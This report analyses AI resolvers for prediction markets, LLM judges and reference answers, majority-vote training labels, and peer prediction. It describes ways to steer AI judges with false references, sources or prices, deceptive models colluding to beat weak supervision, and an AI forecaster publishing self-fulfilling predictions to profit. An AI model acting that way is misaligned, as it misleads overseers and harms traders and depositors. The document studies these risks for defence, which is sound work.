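1. The contract's creator writes the question, the deadline and the conditions that count as "yes". The creator or the platform also chooses the model and writes its instructions.
2. After the deadline, a search program collects news articles, official statistics or price data.
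3. The model reads the rules and the evidence and returns a verdict, often with an explanation and a confidence figure between 0 and 1.
4. The platform pays out on the verdict, or first gives people time to appeal to human judges.

If people can appeal, the AI is the last mover only when nobody does or when the appeal fails.

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot (UMA, 2025) uses several programs to suggest answers to Polymarket questions. One program reads the question and picks a method. For a sports result or a crypto price, the bot writes code to look up the figure at its source, and for most other questions it searches the web. Another program then checks the answer for signs that it was made up, compares it with the market price, and can send the question back for another try.

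### How often are AI resolvers right?

UMA ran the bot on more than 3,000 markets, and about 78% of its answers were correct. Excluding answers of "too early" and 50:50 splits, 95% were correct. The bot scored 99.3% on sports and asset prices, but only 72% on contracts about whether or how often someone says a particular word, because it has to find the right recording and a good transcript. UMA compares these figures with the 98.2% of human proposals that nobody disputes, though an undisputed answer isn't always correct.

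Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test of a system that used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The system had trouble with questions involving time, such as counting someone's posts in a given month or working out which of two announcements came first.

The most detailed study is Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. It used 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and counted an answer as correct if it matched Kalshi's own. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model each received the same packet of up to ten sources per question. The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the methods and as GPT-4o in the results tables.

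| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 59.0% |
| Weakest single model | 81.2% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.1% |

Majority voting answered only 12 more questions correctly than the best single model. Three models that were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would reach about 91% by majority vote. But the actual models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time. The three models came from different companies, but were equivalent to about 1.4 independent models by the formula that Begin and colleagues used for copies of one model.

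The figures don't support Kota's explanation for the poor result after debate, which is that confident but mistaken models talked correct ones out of their answers. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's arguments. Of those changes, 45 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 43 did the opposite, for a net loss of two correct answers. The models must therefore have been right only about 75% or 76% of the time before the debate, well below their scores when tested alone. Something else about that run, perhaps its prompts, made them less accurate.

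Accuracy depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Chainlink | Kota, confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Companies | not reported | 58.0% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Chainlink probably had the easier questions. It used only markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which tend to get more press coverage, and Kota points out that it did not exclude events the model might have learned about in training.

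Kota describes four questions to which all three models answered "no" when the truth was "yes". One was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. The search found several lists of hosts that didn't mention him, and the models concluded that he had not hosted. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level. The search returned only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that it hadn't.

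Agreement among the models helped predict whether their answer was right. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota suggests paying out automatically on the first group and sending everything else to people. But 12 of the 563 answers in the first group were wrong, and the models' output gave no sign of these errors.

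*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 Polymarket questions whose proposed answers traders had challenged. The best model matched the final official answer 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. These rates don't quite measure accuracy, because a model that always matched UMA's voters would also repeat their mistakes. Some of the questions may never have reached a vote, because Polymarket allows a second proposal after the first challenge.

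All of these tests used models well behind those available in late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer reasoning errors, and one that could keep searching might have found out about Glen Powell. It would still have trouble with events nobody has reported and with rules that can be read two ways.

### What is in use?

People still make the final decision at the best-known exchanges. UMA's token holders decide disputes on Polymarket, and Finance Magnates counted more than 1,150 markets that had gone to arbitration by that point in 2026. Kalshi's staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. When UMA announced its bot in June 2025, the bot only published recommendations, and UMA planned to have AI propose answers while people decided disputes.

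Delphi, a betting platform from the AI infrastructure company Gensyn, pays out on an AI model's verdict. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that each market's creator chooses the model before the market opens, and that nobody can alter the model afterwards. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, creators can pick a fast commercial model or a slower open-source one. The open-source option produces a receipt that lets anyone rerun the model and check whether it gives the same answer.

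Rerunning a model shows whether the platform reported the model's verdict honestly, but not whether the verdict is right. It also requires special software, because ordinary models don't always give the same answer to the same question. When Wen and colleagues asked each question three times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on only 64% of the questions, and the most consistent model did so on 96%.

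### The argument for a judge with no stake

The political economist Andrew Hall argues for AI resolvers in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. One of his examples is the 2024 Venezuelan election, on which people had bet more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so the answer depended on whether the contract should follow official announcements or credible reporting.

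Hall proposes recording the exact model and prompt on a blockchain when the contract is created. Traders can read both before they bet, and nobody can change them later. A model without money can't be bribed, and a trader who wanted to corrupt it through its training data would have to act long before the contract existed.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* makes a similar argument mathematically. It calls a resolver credibly neutral if its answer depends on the truth and the state of the world, but never on who has bet what. Gensyn acknowledges that a resolver could meet this condition without being accurate, so accuracy is also required.

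In Gensyn's model, the AI gives a first answer and token holders can overturn it. Let ε (epsilon) be the AI's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. An attacker who wants a wrong answer needs a share of at least α to overturn a correct verdict. If the AI has already made a mistake in the attacker's favour, a share of about 1 − α is enough to stop everyone else from correcting it. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as

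max{ (1 − ε)(1 − α), εα }.

One way to read this is to assume that the attacker's share of the votes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The two terms are then the chance that the AI is right and the attacker can overturn its answer, and the chance that the AI is wrong and the attacker can protect the error. The larger term is smallest when α = 1 − ε, where both equal ε(1 − ε). If bets can influence the first answer, the organiser must plan for a first answer that is always right or always wrong, and the best possible result is 50%.

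The table applies the formula to Gensyn's example of a 5% error rate and to the approximate error rates in Kota's experiment.

| AI's error rate | Votes needed to overturn it | Vulnerability | Votes that can protect an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Gensyn's example) | 95% | 4.8% | 5% |
| 17% (Kota, all questions) | 83% | 14.1% | 17% |
| 34% (Kota, cryptocurrency) | 66% | 22.4% | 34% |

As the last column shows, a 95% threshold lets anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes make the AI's mistakes permanent. In the Iran dispute, the largest voter alone held 16.7%. The higher threshold therefore makes it harder for token holders to overturn the AI's answer when it is right, but much easier for them to protect it when it is wrong. Gensyn also assumes that every voter except the attacker is honest and knows the truth. It describes UMA as deciding by simple majority, although UMA requires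 65%.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in the argument because it runs an AI-settled platform. One of its investors is a16z crypto, which published Hall's article. The case against letting bettors judge their own bets is still a good one.

### What neutrality leaves open

A neutral model can give a false answer if someone has tampered with its sources. Hall mentions a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which somebody allegedly edited to change the result. Gensyn describes an April 2026 contract on the temperature in Paris that relied on a single airport sensor. Its readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, one trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether somebody interfered with the sensor. An AI told to follow that map or sensor would have given the same answer as a person following the same rule.

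Using more sources makes the answer harder to manipulate if the sources are independent. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, describes a model whose probability is a weighted average of what its sources indicate. A false source can move the result by no more than its own weight, which is 5 percentage points if there are 20 equally weighted sources. If ten of the 20 copied the same news report, that report could move it by 50 points. Even 5 points may change the outcome of an all-or-nothing contract, since a fall from 0.52 to 0.47 would turn a "yes" into a "no". One reader replied that the scheme amounts to trusting the sources, in which case the language model is unnecessary. That goes a little too far, because somebody still has to interpret the sources when they disagree or the wording is vague.

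Whoever writes the prompt also has influence. On Delphi, a market's creator writes the settlement prompt, chooses the model, keeps a position and earns 1.5% of trading volume if the market settles successfully. Anyone with a crypto wallet can trade, so a creator could in principle add to that position after writing instructions that favour one side. Other traders can read the prompt before trading, but the advantage might lie in a definition that looks harmless.

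Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for them, so a resolver needs to be predictable more than perfect. This may make the bets fair, but the price then reflects the resolver's expected answer rather than the chance of the event itself. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the resolver misses one in five true "yes" events, perhaps because it treats missing reports as proof of "no". A $1 contract on "yes" is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 cents, and someone who reads that price as a forecast would conclude that the event probably won't happen. Traders who have studied the resolver will also take money from those who have studied only the event.

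A shared resolver makes such knowledge more valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* observes that with thousands of markets settling each month, at least one will probably depend on an edge case in its wording. Different people would probably misjudge different cases, but a single model may repeat the same mistake wherever similar wording appears, and a trading program could search the whole platform for that wording.

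A platform would have difficulty removing the risky contracts in advance. Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from the rules alone which contracts traders would dispute. The models scored between 40% and 57%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the contracts in the test had been disputed.

The market price is also a poor check on an AI judge if the same kind of AI sets the price. Gensyn notes that AI traders on Delphi already set prices on outcomes that AI judges decide, and calls this a "closed loop". If most traders use the same model as the judge, the price will tend to match the verdict even when both are wrong, so the market will look very accurate.

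UMA's bot has a related problem because it compares its answers with the market price. This probably catches many mistakes, but it also lets traders' bets affect whether the bot accepts an answer or tries again, which breaks Gensyn's condition for neutrality. An agent that moves the price just before settlement might therefore influence the bot without changing any of its sources.

### Settling on what contributors submit

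Other designs, such as Della Penna's 2024 mechanism, have a language model judge the contributors' reports. If people can eventually observe the outcome, each contributor's pay falls as the model's forecasting error rises. If they can't, each contributor receives a fixed amount multiplied by the model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how consistent all the reports are.

Suppose the fixed amount is $100 and the model rates a set of honest reports at 0.9, so everyone receives $90. If one person lies and the rating falls to 0.7, everyone receives $70, including the liar. Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium by assuming that any lie will lower the expected rating. Della Penna calls the required conditions very strong, because so many people must hold each piece of information that even a slight exaggeration in the right direction would stand out.

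As in other peer-prediction schemes, contributors might all do well by telling the same false story. If the model rated that story 0.95, each would earn $95. The proof also doesn't cover cases where the model or its operator prefers a particular outcome. In a 2026 follow-up, Della Penna adds a step that turns each written report into an official record under published rules, which restricts what the evaluator can take into account.

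In the evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues, the AI has a narrower job because it only checks the test questions that traders submit about competing language models. In the random draw after K questions, a candidate's chance of winning is proportional to exp(θ/τ), where θ (theta) is the share of questions it answered correctly and τ (tau) is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature makes the leading candidate more likely to win.

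The setting τ also determines how much power the last contributor has. Suppose two candidates are tied after 99 questions and K is 100. If τ is 0.1, the final question can change a candidate's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, from 47.5% to 52.5%. If τ is 0.02, the change can be about 24 points. An organiser who wants the better candidate to win reliably therefore has to collect more evidence or accept a more powerful last mover.

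Hossain and colleagues also prove that the organiser's loss is limited. They guarantee that traders gain very little by withholding evidence, whatever the other traders do, which is a stronger guarantee than the equilibrium in the self-resolving market. Contributors earn more for evidence when the market is less certain.

The guarantee doesn't cover invented evidence, so the result depends heavily on the AI's check. Suppose 80 honest questions leave two candidates tied and the checker wrongly accepts 20 fabricated ones that all favour the same candidate. With τ at 0.1, that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%.

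### Mistakes, manipulation and self-interest

An AI resolver can give a false answer because it is mistaken, because somebody has steered it, or because it has an interest of its own. Mistakes are well documented. The resolvers tested by UMA, Chainlink and Kota gave wrong answers to between 11% and 24% of all questions, and many of the errors came from missing evidence or confusion about time. AI systems can also invent evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* found that AI-written news timelines on Polymarket cited Associated Press articles that didn't exist, although those timelines inform traders and don't settle bets.

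No published case appears to show a trader deliberately steering an AI resolver that settles real bets, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The Ukrainian map and Paris sensor cases involve alleged or suspected tampering with the kinds of sources an AI resolver would also depend on. Kota's debate experiment suggests that arguments from other models occasionally change a model's verdict, but those arguments were sincere, and the changes improved the verdict almost as often as they worsened it.

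There also appears to be no documented case of an AI resolver favouring an answer for its own benefit. This is only weakly reassuring, because the models had nothing to gain in the accuracy tests, which counted errors but didn't record who would have profited from them. A more useful experiment would give a model the same evidence three times, with a bet on "yes", a bet on "no" and no bet, and compare the verdicts. The result would matter most on a platform like Delphi, where AI agents can already hold bets.

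## What happens when AI models are scored against another AI's answer?

AI developers grade too many model answers to pay an expert to check each one, so they often take the reference answer from another model, a vote among several answers or a market price. A model that supplies the reference answer has a last mover's power, even if it doesn't answer last, because the developer scores the other models against its answer.

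### References written by a model

A judge model can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference that another model wrote. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a working benchmark in which people labelled 15 of the 54 directories and a model labelled the other 39. The developers had tuned that model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average. They concede that most of the benchmark measures agreement with the model rather than with people.

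Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested how a wrong reference affects judges. The judges checked the values that AI agents pass to other programs, such as the vehicle number in a car rental. As the reference, a separate model read the whole history of the task and wrote a note stating what each value should be. The researchers then took up to 500 correct notes per benchmark, replaced the right value with a wrong one, and left the rest of the text unchanged.

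On two benchmarks, the four judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often after the change, and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. On a third benchmark, a fixed rule produced the wrong values, and the judges had rejected most of them when they had no note to read. The judges accepted those values at most 20 points more often after the change, but three of the four still accepted correct values 26 to 73 points less often.

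Organisers have good reason to use such notes despite this risk. When Ma and colleagues hid the source of the right value and left wrong ones in view, a judge had a 40% to 49% chance of scoring a right value above a wrong one. An accurate note raised that to at least 98%. Hiding the agent's proposal from the model writing the note also helped, because a writer that could see a wrong proposal was up to six times as likely to name it as the expected value.

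Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges often ignore a wrong reference. They gave 13 judges factual questions with false reference answers and told them to grade according to the reference. The table shows how often four of the judges followed the reference on science questions. "Random" references came from other questions, while "plausible" ones were believable wrong answers.

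| Judge | Followed a random false reference | Followed a plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge ignores the reference, because a judge should follow its instructions. But ignoring the reference also limits what a dishonest reference writer can do. GPT-5 almost never ignored a false reference, and the other judges did so less often when the false answer was plausible.

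The two experiments' results probably differ because of what the judges already knew. A model may have learned the boiling point of water in training, but it can't have learned the number of a particular rental car. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) likewise concludes that a supplied signal's influence depends on the task and the form of the signal. A judge is less likely to have firm knowledge about questions that nobody can check, so a false reference may influence its scores especially strongly on those questions. Ma and colleagues did not test general-purpose frontier models as judges, but GPT-5's compliance in the other experiment gives little reason to expect such models to resist.

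Even an accurate reference can mislead a judge when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that judges checking factual answers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92 with a reference and 0.65 with no evidence. When judges checked summaries, giving them a reference summary instead of the original article didn't help (0.55, against 0.57 with neither) and led them to mark correct sentences as errors. Whoever writes the reference summary can therefore penalise everyone who made a different but reasonable choice about what to include.

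### When the majority supplies the label

A developer with no reference answers can ask a model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Some training methods then reward the model for each answer that matches the majority, which makes that answer more likely in future.

A single vote rarely decides a label set by majority vote. The last of 11 voters on a yes/no question can change the result only if the other ten split evenly. That happens about 25% of the time if those ten guess at random, and about 3% of the time if each is independently right 80% of the time. The larger problem is that one model casts all the votes.

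More votes from the same model make the result more stable but not necessarily more accurate. If the model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 11 answers is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If it answers correctly only 40% of the time, those majorities are *wrong* 75% and 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If the chance of a correct answer is at least γ (gamma) below one half, the majority of m answers is wrong with probability at least

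1 − exp(−2mγ²).

The votes alone can't show which situation the developer is in, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

Training on these labels does less harm than one might expect, at least at first. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on majority labels and compared it with the same model trained on true labels. Each training step used 256 mathematics questions with 16 answers each. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed, but the update from the whole batch pushed the model toward the right answer on 82% of those.

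This happens because every question changes the same model. At the batch sizes tested, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Labeling mistakes specific to one question push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the effects of correct labels add up.

Mistakes that follow a common pattern don't cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed about 20% of the true rewards, the average direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share according to answer length, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 31% by this rule lowered the similarity to −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly the wrong way. Someone trying to corrupt the training would therefore do better to favour one kind of answer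 everywhere than to add random errors.

True labels still produced a better model. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones.

Longer training can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model on majority labels until it answered "1" to almost every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose answer really was 1. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 because its answers almost always agreed with one another. The accuracy of a model with 14 billion parameters rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then slipped to 75.1%. Ye and colleagues prevented most of this decline by letting the training directly adjust only the reasoning, not the words of the final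 answer.

These findings are compatible, because answering "1" everywhere is the kind of shared mistake that Wilson and colleagues expect to do harm, and they analysed only the first 20 steps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that every method it tested for rewarding a model using its own outputs eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that harder questions also produce more false majorities, so the labels are least reliable on the questions where developers most want them.

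### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a vote among them helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

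*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency in much larger collections of models. Two models were more likely to make the same mistake if they came from the same developer or if both were accurate. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

A reference model can favour a related model without anyone intending it, if the two make the same errors. Suppose a model writes the reference answers to 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Model A gets 920 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reference model's. Model B gets 880 right, but it comes from the same developer as the reference model and repeats 80 of its mistakes. Model B would score higher than Model A because those 80 mistakes would be marked correct.

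| | Answers that are right | Answers that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 920 | 828 |
| Model B | 880 | 940 |

Model B is 4 percentage points worse than Model A but appears 11 points better. If Model A's developer then trains it on these scores, it will learn to repeat the reference model's mistakes, much as a forecaster shifts her report toward the final answer she expects.

### Paying models to help predict one another

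Peer prediction, which rewards an answer by its statistical relation to other answers, spreads the power to set the reference among many participants. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, each model takes turns as the "source", whose answer earns the reward, and as the "target", whose answer a third model tries to predict. This third model is called the expert, although it can be much weaker than the others. The source earns

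ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where P is the probability the expert assigns. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 30% chance, and raises this to 45% after reading the source's answer. The source earns ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41. If the source's answer is misleading and lowers the probability to 15%, the source loses 0.69. The organiser adds up these payments over every target and expert, so a model that answers last is only one of the targets that determine anyone else's score.

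The expert has more power than any single target, because its probabilities determine every payment. The design includes a way to pay experts for accurate predictions, but the experiments did not use it and instead relied on the expert being honest.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payment. The paper also proves a weaker result for models with different priors. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model can gain more than ε by being the only one to lie, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

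(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ ).

|A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far the models' priors can differ. Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both 1, so probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts for a question with four possible answers, and about 1.6 million of each for free-form answers of up to about 1,000 characters. Smaller groups may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

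The experiments used far smaller groups. In one, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions, and one had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the models it was scoring. The researchers used its scores to retrain a model they had trained to give deceptive answers. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost and worked better than asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly.

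Weak experts were also surprisingly good at distinguishing honest models from deceptive ones. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. By contrast, judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert relies heavily on the source because it can't work out the answer itself. A false answer therefore makes the expert's predictions much worse, which lowers the source's score further.

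This protection can fail if deceptive models act together. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models earned more than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still earned more when half were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. An agent that can enter many copies of itself could easily reach these proportions, and the theorems don't cover groups that collude.

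A high score also doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 when the expert had 500 million parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded answers directly achieved 0.24. According to the paper, comparing a continuous score with a yes/no label always produces low correlations, but that doesn't explain a negative one. The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

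### Who sways a discussion?

The models in the examples so far answer separately. In a discussion, later models can read earlier answers and may follow the group instead of correcting it.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model debate multiple-choice questions with a stronger one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. On questions where the two sides disagreed when asked alone and the group adopted one side's answer, it adopted the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first in each round, but only 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

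Speaking last did not give the stronger model a last mover's power, because each model still had only one vote. It also had to read two matching answers before giving its first answer. When Xu and colleagues told it to be less agreeable, its share of wins from the last position rose by about 10 points. They also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the models first answered independently and then read one another's answers. Answers placed later had more influence in that experiment, so the effect of order depends on how the organiser runs the discussion.

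Following the group can have larger effects when hundreds of agents act in sequence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 after reading the lyrics. In some runs, each of 720 agents could see how many recommendations every song had already received. The researchers repeated these runs eight times for each of 13 models.

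When the songs also appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. On average, the models' choices moved about four times as far from independent judgement as people's had in a similar experiment, though the comparison is rough, partly because the models were given only lyrics. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level.

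Agents don't always give way, though. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that debaters ended with the option they started with in 92% to 97% of cases. They may be more open to influence before they commit to an answer than afterwards, which matters if an organiser puts an AI last in a self-resolving market. If the AI has no outside interest but tends to follow earlier reports, whoever reports first may have more influence over the reference answer than the AI does.

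### Forecasts scored against a market price

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well AI systems and people predict future events. Each round has 500 questions, half of them from the forecasting platforms Infer, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Forecasters receive the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

In the benchmark's main ranking, a forecaster's market score depends on how much her forecasts improve on the market price. For each forecast, the benchmark takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and subtracts the squared difference between the market price on the due date and the outcome. It then averages the results and converts the average to a scale on which 100 is perfect.

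In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who just submitted the market price given in the prompt would have scored 70.93 as of 11 August 2026. Experienced human forecasters scored 75.6, and an AI system called Cassi scored 76.6. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the experienced humans came close. The benchmark's own models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

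These figures cover only questions with known outcomes. Instead of waiting for the outcome, a benchmark can score an open question against the current market price, but then anyone who moves the price changes everyone's score. Suppose Ana forecasts 0.50 and a rival forecasts 0.55 in a market that stands at 0.50. Ana's squared error is 0 and the rival's is 0.0025. If the rival pushes the price to 0.55, Ana's error becomes 0.0025 and the rival's becomes 0.

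The push can work even if part of it fades. In the Manifold experiment, about three-quarters of a 5-point push remained after a week. If the same share remained here, the price would be about 0.54, still closer to the rival's forecast than to Ana's. Such a push costs very little in a small market. The eventual outcome would correct the score, but a company that wants to advertise a high ranking when it releases a model may not mind a later correction.

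Moving a market price could also affect scores on questions with known outcomes, because ForecastBench uses the price to adjust them. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a trader pushes the price from 0.80 to 0.60 on the due date. This raises the market's expected squared error by 0.04, so everyone who answered the question appears to beat the market by 0.04 more. They keep the same ranking among themselves but gain on forecasters who answered other questions. The human forecasters' market score comes from 57 questions. About 25 such pushes in a set of that size would create an apparent advantage over the market as large as theirs.

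A trader could also move the price earlier, before the benchmark records it to show to forecasters. Many forecasters would probably adjust their forecasts to match, since the benchmark's own models depend heavily on the price. In some of the top 30 entries, more than half of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this resemblance doesn't show how the systems arrived at their forecasts, because outside entrants don't publish their prompts.

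The scoring rules and the Manifold experiment show that a trader could change benchmark scores in this way, but not that anyone has. Dominus compared forecasts with prices and did not investigate who had moved the prices or why. To find out whether anyone has done this, someone would have to look for unusual trades in small markets around the dates when a benchmark records their prices, and check whether the people who made those trades had also entered forecasts.

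## Can the last mover make its own answer come true?

Truth settlement protects forecasters only if their forecasts don't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work on scoring rules relies on it. The assumption can fail when people act on a forecast. For example, a warning that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, which may cause the failure. A last mover is well placed to make such a self-fulfilling prediction because the final forecast is usually the one people read.

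### A forecast that can sink a bank

Suppose depositors watch a published forecast of whether their bank will fail this month. If the forecast is p, the real probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is p = 0.5, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The organiser uses the Brier loss, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, as ForecastBench does. Lower is better, and the rule is strictly proper when forecasts can't affect events. Here the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

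| Published forecast | Real probability of failure | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster who wants a good score will publish 0 or 1, even though each is wrong by 10 percentage points, because an extreme forecast makes what happens to the bank much easier to predict. The log score penalizes certainty more heavily, but the forecasts that score best under it, about 0.04 and 0.96, are still inaccurate. Publishing 0.04 produces an actual probability of 13%.

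The forecaster gets the same score whether it publishes 0 or 1, but the choice matters a great deal to the depositors. An agent with even a tiny bet against the bank would publish 1, raising the chance of failure from 10% to 90% without lowering its score.

The last mover can also change what other forecasters earn. Suppose the market opens at 0.5 and pays each forecaster for reducing the Brier loss, and Ana moves it to 0.2. If it closes there, the bank has a 26% chance of failing and Ana expects to gain 0.054. If a last mover then publishes 1, the chance of failure rises to 90%, Ana expects to lose 0.33, and the last mover expects to gain 0.48. The last mover would expect to gain nothing by publishing 0, because Ana's forecast would be about as good. The last mover therefore does best by contradicting Ana and making her wrong. An honest resolver would have nothing to correct, because the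 organiser would be paying on a real bank failure.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

AI safety researchers ran into this problem when they considered building oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers can change what people do, even though it can't send money or operate machinery. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

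The organiser hides a small, random share of the answers. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answers with a proper scoring rule. In every other case, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. The oracle doesn't know in advance which answers will stay hidden, so its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle gains nothing by influencing the world in which people read its answer, because that world no longer affects its reward.

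Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle would answer 30% and have no incentive to answer 0% or 100% instead. If people read that answer and the chance of failure rises to 34%, the forecast is slightly too low for them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and the only prediction that would have come true after publication was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

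This error may not matter if a forecast is meant to prevent something. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-negating answers, meaning warnings that lead them to avoid the danger. A regulator who reads that a bank has a 30% chance of failing might guarantee its deposits. An ordinary scoring rule could penalise the forecaster for a warning that worked, but a counterfactual oracle would not be penalised.

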